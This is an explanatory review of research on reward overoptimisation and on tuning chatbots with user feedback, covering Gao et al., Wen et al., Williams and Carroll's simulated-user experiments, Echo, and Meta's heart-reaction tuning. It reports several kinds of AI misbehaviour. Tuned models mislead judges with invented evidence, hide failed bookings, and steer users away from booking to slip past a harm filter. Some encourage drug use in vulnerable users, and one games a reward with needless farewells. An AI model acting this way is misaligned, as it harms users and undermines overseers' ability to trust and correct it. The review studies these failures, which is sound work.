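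$$R_{\text{best-of-N}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

Here α and β are fitted constants, different for each method, and this β is not the weight of the KL penalty. Roughly speaking, α describes how fast the gold score rises at first, and β how strongly the curve bends down later. Setting the slope to zero gives the turning points:

$$d^*_{\text{best-of-N}} = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}, \qquad d^*_{\text{RL}} = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$$

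Past that distance, the gold score falls while the proxy score keeps rising. By the same formulas, the gold score has lost all its gain at twice the turning distance for best-of-N, and at about 2.7 times the turning distance for reinforcement learning.

For best-of-N, the KL divergence is ln *N* − (*N* − 1)/*N*, so the number of draws determines the distance *d*. With invented constants α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gain in gold score is 0.99 with 16 draws, peaks at 1.25 with about 1,400 draws (*d* = 2.5), and falls to 1.16 with 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose their best-of-N formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 draws, and it still predicted the gold score well when they tested it with up to 60,000.

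One of their prompts is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With ten draws, the proxy scored a sponge highest. With a hundred, it scored a tornado highest, and the proxy score rose from 0.23 to 0.90 while the gold score fell from 0.48 to −0.34. With 30,000, the top answer was a pothole that damages passing vehicles, and the gold model gave it 0.55, more than it gave the sponge. Results from single prompts are noisy, but this one shows that the gold model, which is itself only a reward model, can also score a wrong answer above the right one.

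Random noise in the proxy cannot explain the downturn. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and that the gold score and the noise are normally distributed with equal variance. Answers that score one point above average on the proxy will then score half a point above average on gold, on average, so the expected gold gains are smaller than the proxy gains but never become losses. Gao and colleagues think the downturn comes mainly from answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep giving longer answers higher scores after extra length has stopped helping.

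Larger proxies and more labels weakened the effect. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies hardly beat chance. A larger language model started from a better score but peaked at almost the same distance. The KL penalty was disappointing here too. At any given distance, training with it gave no better gold score than training without it, so it worked much like stopping early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

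Fresh labels may help more. If a developer covers the distance *d* in *k* equal stages and trains a new reward model on fresh labels at each stage, the reinforcement-learning formula predicts an extra gold score of β*d* ln *k*, provided that the constants stay the same and the distances add up. Gao and colleagues derived this prediction but did not test it. If it holds, the cheap on-policy data from a live product is an advantage.

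Later work found the same curve in methods such as DPO, which have no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4 as the judge instead of a gold score. The reinforcement-learning formula fitted GPT-4's judgments with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL. Correcting for answer length did not remove the downturn and may have made it worse. Developers cannot use the curve to work out how many ratings to collect. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues varied the amount of preference data without finding an explicit law for it.

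These experiments isolate the step from reactions to a learned score. The downturn appeared even though the gold model's labels were correct by definition. Gao and colleagues say their design leaves out the other gap, between what people choose and what they want. A developer who tunes on product signals faces both problems.

### Wrong answers that convince the judges

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tuned two 7-billion-parameter models on demonstrations, applied reinforcement learning to each, and compared the versions before and after, using human judges and tasks with known answers. This comparison is cleaner than InstructGPT's because each demonstration-tuned model was the starting point for the reinforcement learning.

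In the first task, the model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. One reward model was trained on the judgments of people who evaluated such arguments without a time limit. Another was trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors enter prompts and pick the better of two models' answers. The second task was programming, where the reward was 1 if a program passed the two easiest tests for a problem, because a pilot study had shown that human judges mostly wrote a few simple tests.

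Thirty-five experienced readers judged the answers to questions, with three minutes for each. Ten students with programming experience judged the programs, with ten minutes for each, and could run them. The judges did not know which version had produced an answer, and they earned more money for correct verdicts. The false-positive rate in the table is how often they accepted a wrong answer, counting only problems that both versions got wrong.

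| Task and reward | Change in approval (percentage points) | Judges' error rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, annotators' evaluations | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' answers were correct barely more often than before. When the annotators' evaluations were the reward, the judges were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance. The false-positive rate rose by about 24 points whether the evaluations came from careful annotators or Arena visitors.

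The tuned models became better at defending mistakes. In one example, a model supported a wrong answer about open-access journals with made-up quotations full of economic statistics, and a judge wrote that the statistics showed the answer was right. The starting model also invented evidence, but its evidence was sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical, which made it easier to spot. The tuned programming model wrote tangled code with fewer helper functions. On one problem, its program passed every test the judge wrote but only 27% of the full set. The starting model's program failed the judge's first test but passed 58% of the full set.

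Wen and colleagues checked whether the judges had become careless. The readers used their full three minutes for both versions of the model, and the students spent slightly longer on the tuned model's programs. In each of the three set-ups, at least 71% of the judges made more errors when judging the tuned model. When the researchers rewarded actual correctness instead, correctness improved and the models misled people far less often, so the problem came mainly from the reward rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

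The time limits probably made the effect larger. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which is more than most people can read in three minutes, but users often spend no longer than that on a chatbot's answer. The programming result is weaker evidence because the researchers built a narrow reward themselves, although that reward agreed with individual students' verdicts almost as well as the students agreed with one another. The models are also small and old, but experiments on quarrels by Cheng and colleagues have since found a related problem with more recent ones.

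An automatic check also failed. Wen and colleagues trained a detector on the models' internal activity. This method had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately built to write flawed programs, but it did little better than guessing on their own tuned model.

### Learning from what users write

A thumbs-down carries little information, but users often say what was wrong. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) looked for such comments in two public collections of logs. LMSYS contains conversations from Chatbot Arena, where people go to test models. WildChat comes from a service that gave people free access to GPT models in exchange for their logs, so its prompts are closer to everyday use.

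The researchers labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations. In the later turns, more than half contained feedback on the previous answer. Most of this feedback was negative, with users rephrasing the request, pointing out an error, explaining how to fix it or asking for missing information. Praise was rare and unreliable. In LMSYS, the prompts that led to praise were of lower quality than random ones, and many came from people who were trying to get a model to do something harmful and praised it when it complied. In WildChat, however, praise tended to follow clear and demanding prompts.

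Finding the feedback automatically was hard too. On the fully labelled conversations, GPT-4o-mini identified only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none.

Liu and colleagues then tested whether the content of a complaint was useful for training. They took 1,000 criticised answers from each collection and had a stronger model write replacements, either from the user's original prompt alone or from the prompt, the old answer and the complaint. The replacements served as demonstrations for supervised tuning. Using the complaints helped on MTBench, a test of short questions written by people, but not on WildBench, whose questions are longer and more complex. Liu and colleagues also report that a simpler approach, training towards praised answers and away from criticised ones, can make a model worse.

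A comparison of the replacement answers for LMSYS suggests why the benefit was limited. A reward model rated answers written with the complaint in view higher than answers written from scratch 48% of the time when it was given the complaint, but only 19% of the time when it was given just the original prompt. A complaint often adds a requirement that the prompt didn't contain. For example, the candle-seller might reply that the rent covers the whole building and that she will sublet two floors. A new answer that calls the rent manageable would then be right for her. But using that answer as a demonstration for her first message would teach the model to call a rent manageable when it exceeds the expected sales.

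These scores come from a reward model, not from the users who complained. The stronger model also accounted for much of the improvement, since even the answers it wrote from scratch beat the criticised originals in more than 80% of comparisons.

*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) takes individual users into account by training on their long conversation histories as well as their written feedback. It reports clear improvements when results are judged against each user's own needs. But its method is a form of reinforcement learning, so turning feedback into something like a demonstration would not by itself remove the need for a score. The experiments also used a fixed set of conversations, so they did not test the paper's proposal that a deployed model should keep learning from its own conversations.

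### Corrections as demonstrations

Code gives a more direct route, because a programmer who dislikes a suggestion usually writes the right code in its place. *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) trains on that code. The system works with CodeBuddy, a programming assistant that more than 10,000 people at Tencent Cloud use each day.

When the assistant makes a suggestion, the software records the code just before and just after the cursor. It then tracks the code between those two points until the user moves to another file or changes the surrounding code. It treats whatever is there at that moment as what the assistant should have suggested. A second language model shortens this code so that a user can check it in a few seconds, and a filter removes faulty or unsafe code. The final step is ordinary demonstration tuning on the result, with the same loss as for a contractor's answers.

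This removes part of the extra step, because training doesn't need a reward model to infer what a click meant, and the developer can read the target code before training begins. Over five months, the share of suggestions that users accepted rose from 25.7%, for a model tuned only on conventional data, to 35.7%. Among users outside the company, it rose from 25.0% to 37.6%. The internal figures don't isolate the effect of the corrections, because they compare different months and the researchers kept improving the filters and the mix of data during that time.

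Users' reactions also affect tuning on demonstrations in other ways. If a user accepts a suggestion unchanged, the model's own code becomes the demonstration, including any mistakes. Suppose users keep tidy but faulty suggestions 35% of the time and sound ones 30% of the time. Training only on what they keep would multiply the odds of faulty code by about 1.17 in each round, and by about 4.7 over ten rounds. The code that users write after rejecting a suggestion dilutes this effect. Dong and colleagues also used A/B tests to help choose how much of each kind of example to include, which optimises for users' behaviour even though every example is a demonstration.

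Dong and colleagues call their production measures "un-gamifiable", which seems too strong. An assistant can raise its acceptance rate by suggesting nothing when it is unsure, and Echo deliberately includes examples that teach the model when to do this. Withholding suggestions can't fully explain the improvement, because the assistant's share of all code also rose, from 35.2% to 38.3%. But neither measure shows whether the code was good. Dong and colleagues also warn that the code a developer leaves behind may be a temporary "compromise", such as a quick workaround, which the model will then learn to suggest.

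## Simulated users: what a model learns when some of them reward bad advice

The judges whom Wen and colleagues recruited all wanted the right answer, but chatbot users want different things, and a few may reward advice that harms them. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024, accepted at ICLR 2025), Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested what a model learns from such users. They had other language models play the users, because repeatedly retraining a live chatbot would have been expensive and giving real people harmful advice is ethically doubtful.

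### The training loop

The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model from 2024 that had already had safety training. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 130,000 opening situations. In each round, the current version of Llama answered a fresh batch of them, and another language model rated each answer from 1 to 10 from the user's point of view. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down, and dropped the rest. They trained Llama on these examples for one pass with KTO, the method for single reactions, and started the next round with the updated model. This is much like a company retraining its chatbot every week on that week's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

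Llama-3-8B-Instruct also simulated the users in three of the four settings. The fourth used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini because Llama's simulated users were not realistic enough. GPT-4o-mini also scored most of the answers for harm, but these harm scores did not affect the reward. Training ran until the ratings stopped rising. The researchers then examined the version with the highest rating, since a developer would probably release that one.

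| Setting | Situation | What earned a high rating | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | A user struggles with drinking, gambling, theft or the like | Support for the harmful urge | To encourage it |
| Booking help | A user wants a ticket, room or table, and the booking tool fails | No mention of an error | To claim success or steer the user away from booking |
| Advice on actions | A user wonders whether to try something risky, such as smoking | A good mood, which followed if the user had gone ahead | To leave out the risks |
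| Political questions | A user's question hints at his or her politics | Agreement | To agree with even extreme views |

Before training, the model mostly behaved well, except in some of the advice conversations and in its tendency to agree with users about politics. Harmful answers appeared within a few rounds of training and became more extreme. In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a lottery habit was thinking of taking medicine from work to sell. The tuned model called this a temporary loan and praised her for being proactive.

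In early experiments, Williams and colleagues got similar results without KTO by keeping only the best-rated conversations and training on them with ordinary supervised fine-tuning, though training was slower and less reliable. A developer who turns well-rated answers into demonstrations therefore still faces the problem, which fits the worry about Echo's training on code that users happened to keep.

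### How the booking assistant learned to hide an error

In one of the booking conversations, a user wants to surprise her parents with tickets to a Broadway show. The assistant asks for the date and the theatre, she supplies them, and the assistant calls a search tool. The tool returns a database error, as it does in every conversation in this setting. The user sees only the assistant's next message, not the call or the error.

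An honest assistant would report the error. But the simulated user is instructed to dislike errors, so this answer tends to get a low rating, and KTO makes it less likely. Occasionally the model samples an answer that glosses over the error, and KTO reinforces it because it gets a better rating. Over the rounds, the model learned to claim that the booking had gone through. Sometimes it asked for more details as though it had never called the tool, or questioned whether the trip was a good idea.

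Williams and colleagues concede that a tool that always fails is unrealistic. Because it always failed, no honest answer could report a successful booking. The assistant's instructions also made it easier to hide failures by stating that users would not know about an error unless the assistant mentioned it, which a developer would be unwise to write. But this hint can't fully explain the model's behavior after training, because the model behaved well with the same instructions before training. Training on ratings also overrode an instruction not to give ticket details that had not come from a successful call.

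Every user in this setting lacks the same piece of information, so none of them has to be gullible to reward bad advice. Similarly, the candle-seller could not tell that the growth rate in her answer was made up. A real user would find out when no ticket arrived, but she might already have pressed thumbs-up by then.

### Two users in a hundred

In therapy conversations, many people would rather hear a hard truth about their drinking than an excuse for it, so Williams and colleagues created two kinds of user for this setting. Users whose profiles suggested they depended on the chatbot's advice rewarded encouragement of the harmful behaviour, while users whose profiles suggested independence rewarded answers that advised against it. The model saw the profile as notes from earlier conversations, similar to the memory feature in some chatbots.

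The researchers then reduced the share of exploitable users to 2%. The model still learned to encourage those users' harmful urges, about as often as when they were much more common, and it treated the other 98% appropriately. In a test of a model trained with 10% exploitable users, a man three days off methamphetamine and exhausted at work asked whether a small dose would get him through the week. The model told him to take it when his profile described him as dependent on the chatbot, but advised against it when the profile described him as willing to examine what his addiction did to his family.

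Suppose, for illustration, that exploitable users rate encouragement 8 and sound advice 4, while everyone else rates encouragement 2 and sound advice 8. A model would then get the highest ratings by encouraging the exploitable users and giving everyone else sound advice.

| The model's behaviour | Rating from the 2% | Rating from the 98% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound advice for everyone | 4 | 8 | 7.92 |
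| Encouragement for everyone | 8 | 2 | 2.12 |
| Encouragement for the 2% only | 8 | 8 | 8.00 |

Treating the two groups differently gives the highest average, but by only 0.08 points. A developer watching the average would hardly notice the change and might take it for a small improvement.

It may seem odd that so small a group has any influence, but under the KL-penalised objective, the best distribution of answers to a prompt depends only on the starting model and on the rewards for that prompt. How often the prompt occurs doesn't enter into it. If the profile is part of the prompt, the 98% can't outvote the 2%, because they are rewarding answers to different prompts. They can do so only when the two kinds of user send the same prompt. The model then faces an average reward, in which *q* is the share of exploitable users among those who send it:

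$$\bar r(x,y) = q\, r_{\text{exploitable}}(x,y) + (1-q)\, r_{\text{other}}(x,y)$$

With the ratings above, encouragement would then pay only if *q* were over 60%.

This describes an ideal optimum, which KTO only approximates. A real model also needs enough examples to learn from. In a post with the same title as the paper, Williams and colleagues argue that the number of such examples probably matters more than their share. In a product with a million rated conversations, a 2% share is 20,000 examples.

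Taking words like "dependent" out of the profiles would not be much of a defence. In follow-up experiments, in which half the users were exploitable, Williams and colleagues varied the clues:

- They made the two groups' profiles differ only in favourite colour, red for exploitable users and blue for the others. The model learned the harmful behaviour faster than before, possibly because a description of someone as gullible had made it more careful.
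- They removed the profile and made the opening messages hard to tell apart. The model struggled when it had to answer at once, but not when the conversation lasted two turns.
- They gave both groups identical openings, so that only the later conversation could reveal the difference. The model behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with exploitable users and in 20% of those with others.

In the last variant, some users who would have rewarded good advice got bad advice because the model misclassified them.

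A model can target people this way only if it has information about the person judging its answers. Annotators usually rate answers to somebody else's prompts, so the model has no information about them individually and can exploit only the weaknesses that annotators tend to share. Williams and colleagues consider this an important advantage of annotators over users. The advantage disappears when annotators hold the conversations themselves, as they do in some projects.

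### Safety data and a filter

Developers who see harmful answers emerging would presumably try to train them away. Williams and colleagues added two public safety datasets, split into good and bad examples, to every round of training. Even when this data made up as much as 75% of the training set, it did not reduce the harmful behaviour much. One likely reason is that safety data consists of other people's prompts. It can teach a model to refuse a stranger's dangerous request without changing which answers earn a high rating from a user whose profile mentions dependence.

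Next, before each training step, the researchers used GPT-4o-mini to remove conversations in which the assistant had behaved harmfully, however the user had rated them. Different versions of this filter used a plain instruction, a long list of principles, or a five-point harm scale with a strict cut-off. The researchers also tried using the removed conversations as negative examples. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version worked best in every case, and none solved the problem.

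After the filter stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, the model learned to talk users out of booking. In *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, a talk on the work, Carroll gives the example of a user who wanted tickets for an international film festival. The assistant replied that watching several films with subtitles can be tiring, and suggested trying a shorter one first. The filter failed even though its input included the failed tool call and explicit instructions that hiding errors counts as deception. The reply contains no false statement about a booking, so the filter is less likely to flag it and the user is less likely to object. A user who is told that a booking went through will eventually discover that it didn't, but one who decides to stay at home may never learn that there was an error. Carroll compares this to whack-a-mole, because the model is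 still rewarded for hiding the error after the filter has removed one way of doing it.

Filtering failed for another reason in therapy talk, where the model became harmful even though the filter caught most of the harmful conversations. Williams and colleagues think it extrapolated from the mild examples that remained. Suppose the filter removes every answer that tells a user to drink. Among the remaining answers, one that sympathises with the wish to drink may still get a better rating than one that warns against it. Training moves the model towards sympathy, the next round's answers go a little further, and the process repeats. Eventually the filter was removing nearly all the therapy conversations, but on this account the few it let through still moved the model in the same direction. If this explanation is right, removing harmful examples isn't enough. The developer would also have to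 check that, among harmless answers, the ones slightly closer to harm don't consistently get better ratings, which is much harder.

At the end of his talk, Carroll took a question about training a model to recognise exploitable users and dropping their feedback. He thought the tuned model might already have learned which traits make a user vulnerable, but said he needed to think more about the idea.

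### Tests that miss the change

Williams and colleagues tested their tuned models on two public sycophancy benchmarks and one toxicity benchmark. The first sycophancy benchmark measures whether a model changes its answers to quiz questions when the user suggests an answer. The second measures whether its feedback on poems, arguments and solutions to mathematics problems becomes more positive when the user claims to like the work. In the toxicity benchmark, the model completes unfinished sentences.

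Even when every simulated user had rewarded bad behaviour, the sycophancy scores often barely changed. They got slightly worse after training on therapy talk and political questions, and stayed about the same after training on booking help. After training on advice, the model became less sycophantic by these measures, while its advice became more harmful. When only 2% of users were exploitable, the scores were no different from the starting model's.

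Safety data made the benchmarks more misleading. It lowered the therapy model's sycophancy and toxicity scores without making its therapy much safer. A developer who compared only these scores before and after tuning would have concluded that the version with safety data was the best.

The harmful habits also appeared outside the setting where the model had learned them. For instance, a model trained only on advice also claimed that failed bookings had succeeded. The benchmarks probably didn't detect the change because quiz questions contain no profile of a dependent user and no hidden error. When a commenter asked whether such a profile would change the results, the researchers guessed that adding one to every benchmark prompt would make the scores much worse.

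The alternative is to read the model's answers to the kinds of prompts it was trained on. GPT-4o-mini could judge these answers for therapy and politics, where the harm was obvious, but often missed the subtler steering in the other two settings. A small subgroup also needs its own sample, since a hundred random conversations would include only about two with exploitable users.

The model's reasoning did not give a reliable warning either. When the researchers had the therapy model write out its aims in a scratchpad hidden from the user, it nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user. In one deliberately extreme test, the profile recorded that thousands of doctors were certain methamphetamine would kill the man asking about it, yet only one of 20 answers advised against taking it. The scratchpad instructions were unusual, however, and a model's written reasoning may not reflect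 how it arrives at an answer.

### Whether real users behave like this

The researchers instructed the simulated users to reward bad advice. In the overspending conversations, for example, exploitable users wanted the chatbot to affirm their decision to overspend. The experiment therefore can't show how many real people would reward such an answer. Williams and colleagues reply that they meant to show that these behaviours can emerge, not how often they do, and that a small minority of such users is enough to produce them.

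That reply is convincing for therapy talk, where the researchers tested a small minority of users who reward bad advice. The booking setting doesn't need it, since no user there can see the error. The reply is less convincing for the advice setting, which the researchers call unrealistic. In that setting, GPT-4o-mini estimated how likely the user was to take up smoking, for example, and a random draw decided whether it happened. A user who went ahead reported a good experience and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. Some people do enjoy their first cigarette, but the researchers did not run this setting with only a few such users.

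They also point to the experiments by Wen and colleagues with real people, but those judges were checking facts and code and did not want to hear that a bad plan was good. The best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm occurred on platforms known to train on user feedback. This is suggestive evidence, though companion apps may also attract more vulnerable people.

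Model size also limits the study. The researchers repeated the experiment with Google's Gemma 2 models, up to 27 billion parameters, and harmful behaviour rose in those too. They expect stronger training methods to make the behaviour worse, but their attempts to train on conversations of up to ten turns were too unstable to show this.

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) later extended parts of the experiment in *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*. They simulated a mixture of ordinary and biased users and trained the assistant on 20,000 of their conversations. When 10% of the users were biased, the assistant became markedly less honest. The main benchmarks test whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure, which may be why these benchmarks detected the kind of change that quiz questions can miss.

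Hu and colleagues also found that bad demonstrations can do more damage than their share of the training data suggests. When 1% of an otherwise ordinary training set consisted of wrong medical advice, the honesty score of one 7-billion-parameter model fell by 25%. A Llama model's score fell by only 8%, and on a separate deception test it did better with 5% bad examples than with none, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Still, the results are evidence that demonstration tuning doesn't simply make a model repeat a fault as often as it appears in the examples.

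*Moloch's Bargain* (2025) trained models to win over simulated audiences in three tasks, and small gains in success came with sharp increases in deception and other harmful content. In one task, the models wrote product descriptions, and those that sold better to simulated customers also made real people more likely to buy. What a model learns from simulated people therefore seems to work on real people, at least for sales.

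The best evidence about real users comes from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026). It analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude, looking for those that might distort a user's beliefs or in which the user left value judgements or personal decisions to the model. Severe cases of even the most common type made up fewer than one conversation in a thousand. About one conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable. That is a sixth of the share that Williams and colleagues tested, but vulnerable users are not necessarily the ones who reward bad advice.

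In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm had a higher thumbs-up rate than the baseline. This is close to the assumption the simulation required, although people who choose to rate a conversation may differ from those who don't, and Sharma and colleagues measured the potential for harm more often than harm itself. They also tested a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, and it sometimes scored the more disempowering of two replies higher. None of these studies retrained a model on real users' reactions to see whether it would learn to single out the vulnerable ones.

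## Meta AI's Love Reactions: training on a heart emoji

In the Meta AI chatbot, users can press and hold a message to attach a heart, which Meta calls a Love Reaction. Han and colleagues at Meta trained a reward model to predict these hearts, used it to tune the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, and tested the results on live users. They did not look for effects on vulnerable people.

### Why Meta chose the heart

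Han and colleagues admit that choosing a signal often begins with "vibes", but they also wanted a reaction that was plentiful enough to train on, clearly positive or negative, and correlated with long-term satisfaction. Only about 0.1% of messages get a heart, but Meta has so much traffic that this still gave them 100,000 examples.

To check the link between Love Reactions and satisfaction, they used a logistic regression to predict which new users would still be active 8 to 14 days after their first day. It controlled for several differences between users, including how many prompts they sent on the first day and how often they generated images.

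| First-day reaction | Change in the odds of retention when its ratio rises by 10 percentage points |
|---|---|
| Heart | +8% |
| Thumbs-up | +5% |
| Thumbs-down | −7% |

If 30% of users normally stay, 8% higher odds would mean that about 31.6% do. But a 10-point rise is very large for such a rare reaction, roughly the difference between someone who never gives a heart and someone who gives one to every tenth message.

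The regression compares different people, so it can't show that a model that earns more hearts will keep more users. Someone who already likes chatbots will probably give more hearts and come back more, even if giving hearts has no effect on coming back. *The Noise Is the Signal* (Provenzano, 2026) illustrates the usual worry with clickbait. Customers who click more tend to buy more, but a misleading headline can raise clicks and lower purchases.

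Such a correlation still has some value. Provenzano studied 69 candidate metrics in 262 past experiments at an online platform. Metrics that correlated more strongly with the long-term goal across customers also tended to track it better across experiments, with a rank correlation of 0.65. Meta's regression is therefore a sensible way to shortlist signals, but it is weak evidence for choosing the top-ranked one.

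Past experiments would give a stronger test. *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments* (Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues, 2023) used 307 A/B tests of a recommendation system to find short-term metrics whose changes tracked changes in the long-term one. According to *Evaluating for the Long Term* (2026), experts from 15 online platforms generally preferred this method to using observational data, but few platforms have enough long experiments. The method can also exaggerate the link between the metrics, as *Learning the Covariance of Treatment Effects Across Many Weak Experiments* (2024) demonstrates with data from Netflix. Both metrics are measured on the same users, so chance differences between the test groups can move them together.

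In A/B tests of ten earlier models, Meta had measured how often users reacted with a heart emoji. Han and colleagues don't report whether the models that received more hearts also kept more users.

### A reward model for hearts

The reward model, called P[Love], is based on the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. Each training example contains up to ten turns of conversation, the latest prompt, the answer, and a label for whether the answer got a heart. A random million messages would include only about 1,000 hearts, so the researchers oversampled hearts until they made up 10% of a million examples.

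This multiplies the odds of a heart in the data by about 111, so the scores are too high to read as probabilities. It doesn't necessarily change which of two answers scores higher, and training that picks the best of several answers depends on that ranking.

The other 900,000 examples are mostly ordinary answers that got no reaction, so even a correct conversion of ounces to grams counts as a negative. If hardly anyone gives hearts to unit conversions, right and wrong conversions will both score near zero, and the model will learn little from the score about how to tell them apart.

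On 5,000 later conversations, P[Love] scored a message that received a heart above one that didn't about 85% of the time. The two messages usually come from different conversations, so a reward model that only detected the end of a friendly chat might also do well on this test. Tuning depends on a harder comparison, between different answers to the same prompt.

Han and colleagues tested whether training on single answers can teach a reward model to make that comparison, using a public dataset from Anthropic. They randomly kept one answer from each pair and labelled it 1 if it had won and 0 if it had lost. This reward model was only about 3% less accurate at ranking pairs than one trained on the full pairs. But because the answers were kept at random, a 1 was equally likely for every prompt, so the prompt didn't help predict the label. In Meta's logs, the prompt strongly predicts whether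 an answer gets a heart, so a reward model trained on hearts would probably lose more accuracy.

### Three versions of the chatbot

The researchers trained three versions of Llama with different weights on P[Love]. They also used a helpfulness reward model (weight 0.7), trained on annotators' comparisons, and a safety reward model (weight 0.3). For each prompt, the language model wrote four answers, and training with a KL penalty made the highest-scoring one more likely. The researchers then randomly assigned live users to the three versions, each of which answered at least a million prompts.

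| Measure | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on P[Love] | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Average P[Love] score | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
| Live heart rate compared with baseline | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Refusals of acceptable requests | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

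With the aggressive version, heart reactions rose from about 1,000 to about 1,280 per million prompts. The 95% confidence interval for that gain is 19% to 37%, while the moderate version's is about 1% to 19%. Both intervals assume that prompts are independent, but one user can send many prompts and may give hearts freely. If allowing for this made the standard error a tenth larger, the moderate version's gain would no longer be statistically significant, whereas the aggressive version's would be significant even if the standard error doubled.

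Han and colleagues describe the losses in helpfulness as 4% and 16%, but percentages mean little for Bradley-Terry scores. The aggressive version's gap of 0.25 points means that annotators would prefer the baseline's answer about 56% of the time, compared with about 52% for the moderate version.

Some of this loss may have come from adding another goal, whatever that goal was. The researchers attribute the loss to a fixed training budget, since more optimisation for hearts leaves less for helpfulness. If the weights set each goal's share of that budget, the share for helpfulness falls from 70% in the baseline to 54% in the aggressive version. A fourth version that gave the hearts' share to an unrelated goal would have shown how much of the loss came from hearts.

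The paper's introduction also claims that hearts rose "while maintaining helpfulness and safety". This overstates the result, because safety violations rose by more than one percentage point in both tuned versions. Filtering the training data with a safety classifier barely reduced P[Love]'s bias against justified refusals, so the researchers relied on the separate safety reward to compensate.

The most visible change was in tone. Answers became more "bubbly" and had more exclamation marks, but stayed about the same length. In one comparison, a user says the day is going badly. The baseline asks what is wrong, while the answer that P[Love] scores higher adds that tough times are temporary and lists sources of support.

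Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support, and casual chat and companionship. Users had already given the most hearts in these kinds of conversation, so the 28% average is weaker evidence about requests such as checking a business plan.

### Learning to say goodbye

The tuned versions also said goodbye more often, sometimes with the words "Bye! Sending Love!" In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get a heart, because people often give one as a pleasant conversation ends. This is probably another case of confounding, in which hearts given for a good conversation are attributed to the farewell. In one example from Han and colleagues, a user repeatedly types gibberish and the aggressive version says goodbye every time. In another, a high-scoring reply to a user's greeting begins "Hello! It was nice chatting with you."

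The researchers combined the rewards in a way that made this easier. Each reward model had its own set of prompts, so the helpfulness model did not score answers to the prompts used for hearts. On those prompts, a needless farewell could earn a high reward without any penalty for being unhelpful, and only the KL penalty discouraged it.

Han and colleagues report visible reward hacking only in the aggressive version, where they saw repeated farewells. But the share of answers containing "bye" nearly tripled in the moderate version, and both tuned versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. The moderate version had about three-fifths of the aggressive version's increase in "bye" but only a third of its gain in hearts. A developer who looked only for absurd conversations would have missed most of this change.

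Still, farewells probably account for little of the overall gain. The aggressive version included "bye" in about 2 more answers per hundred. If each of those answers was twice as likely as average to get a heart, they would raise the heart rate by about 2%, compared with the overall gain of 28%. Much of the rest presumably came from the warmer tone.

### Does the 0.95 correlation survive training?

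Before tuning a model on heart reactions, Han and colleagues checked whether P[Love] could predict how live users would react to a new model. They scored ten earlier models' answers to a fixed set of 10,000 prompts and found a correlation of 0.95 between the average scores and the changes in the rate of heart reactions in A/B tests. With only ten models, a standard calculation gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.80 to 0.99, but even 0.80 would be useful. Han and colleagues conclude that Meta could use the score to block models that would earn fewer hearts, alongside separate checks of helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety.

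None of the ten models had been trained directly for hearts, which matters because of Goodhart's law. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) base their definition of reward hacking on the same idea in *Correlated Proxies*. They call a proxy reasonable if it correlates with the true goal under some base policy, such as the model before optimisation. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy gives worse results on the true goal than the base policy did. In their traffic simulator, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes when cars drive normally. When they trained a few self-driving cars to maximise average speed, the correlation broke down and commutes got longer.

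The P[Love] score predicted the change in hearts fairly well. Its average was 18% higher than the baseline's for the moderate version and 33% higher for the aggressive one. The live gains in hearts were smaller but in the same order, at 9.7% and 28%. Two tuned models are too few to establish whether this pattern would continue at higher weights, and the paper reports no version with a weight above 0.3. The score is a poorer release check once it has been the training target, since a successfully tuned model will score well whether or not users like it.

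The 0.95 figure doesn't show whether better answers get more hearts, because both quantities in it concern hearts. The helpfulness scores give a hint. Han and colleagues found that hearts and helpfulness were generally positively correlated, yet helpfulness fell as they put more weight on hearts. If we take the helpfulness score as a rough stand-in for the true goal, this is the pattern Laidlaw and colleagues describe. The drop could also be explained by the smaller share of training spent on helpfulness.

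According to *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), whether an imperfect proxy makes answers worse depends on how its errors relate to the behaviour that optimisation favours. P[Love] overrates cheerful farewells, which is a problem because a language model can add them to almost any conversation.

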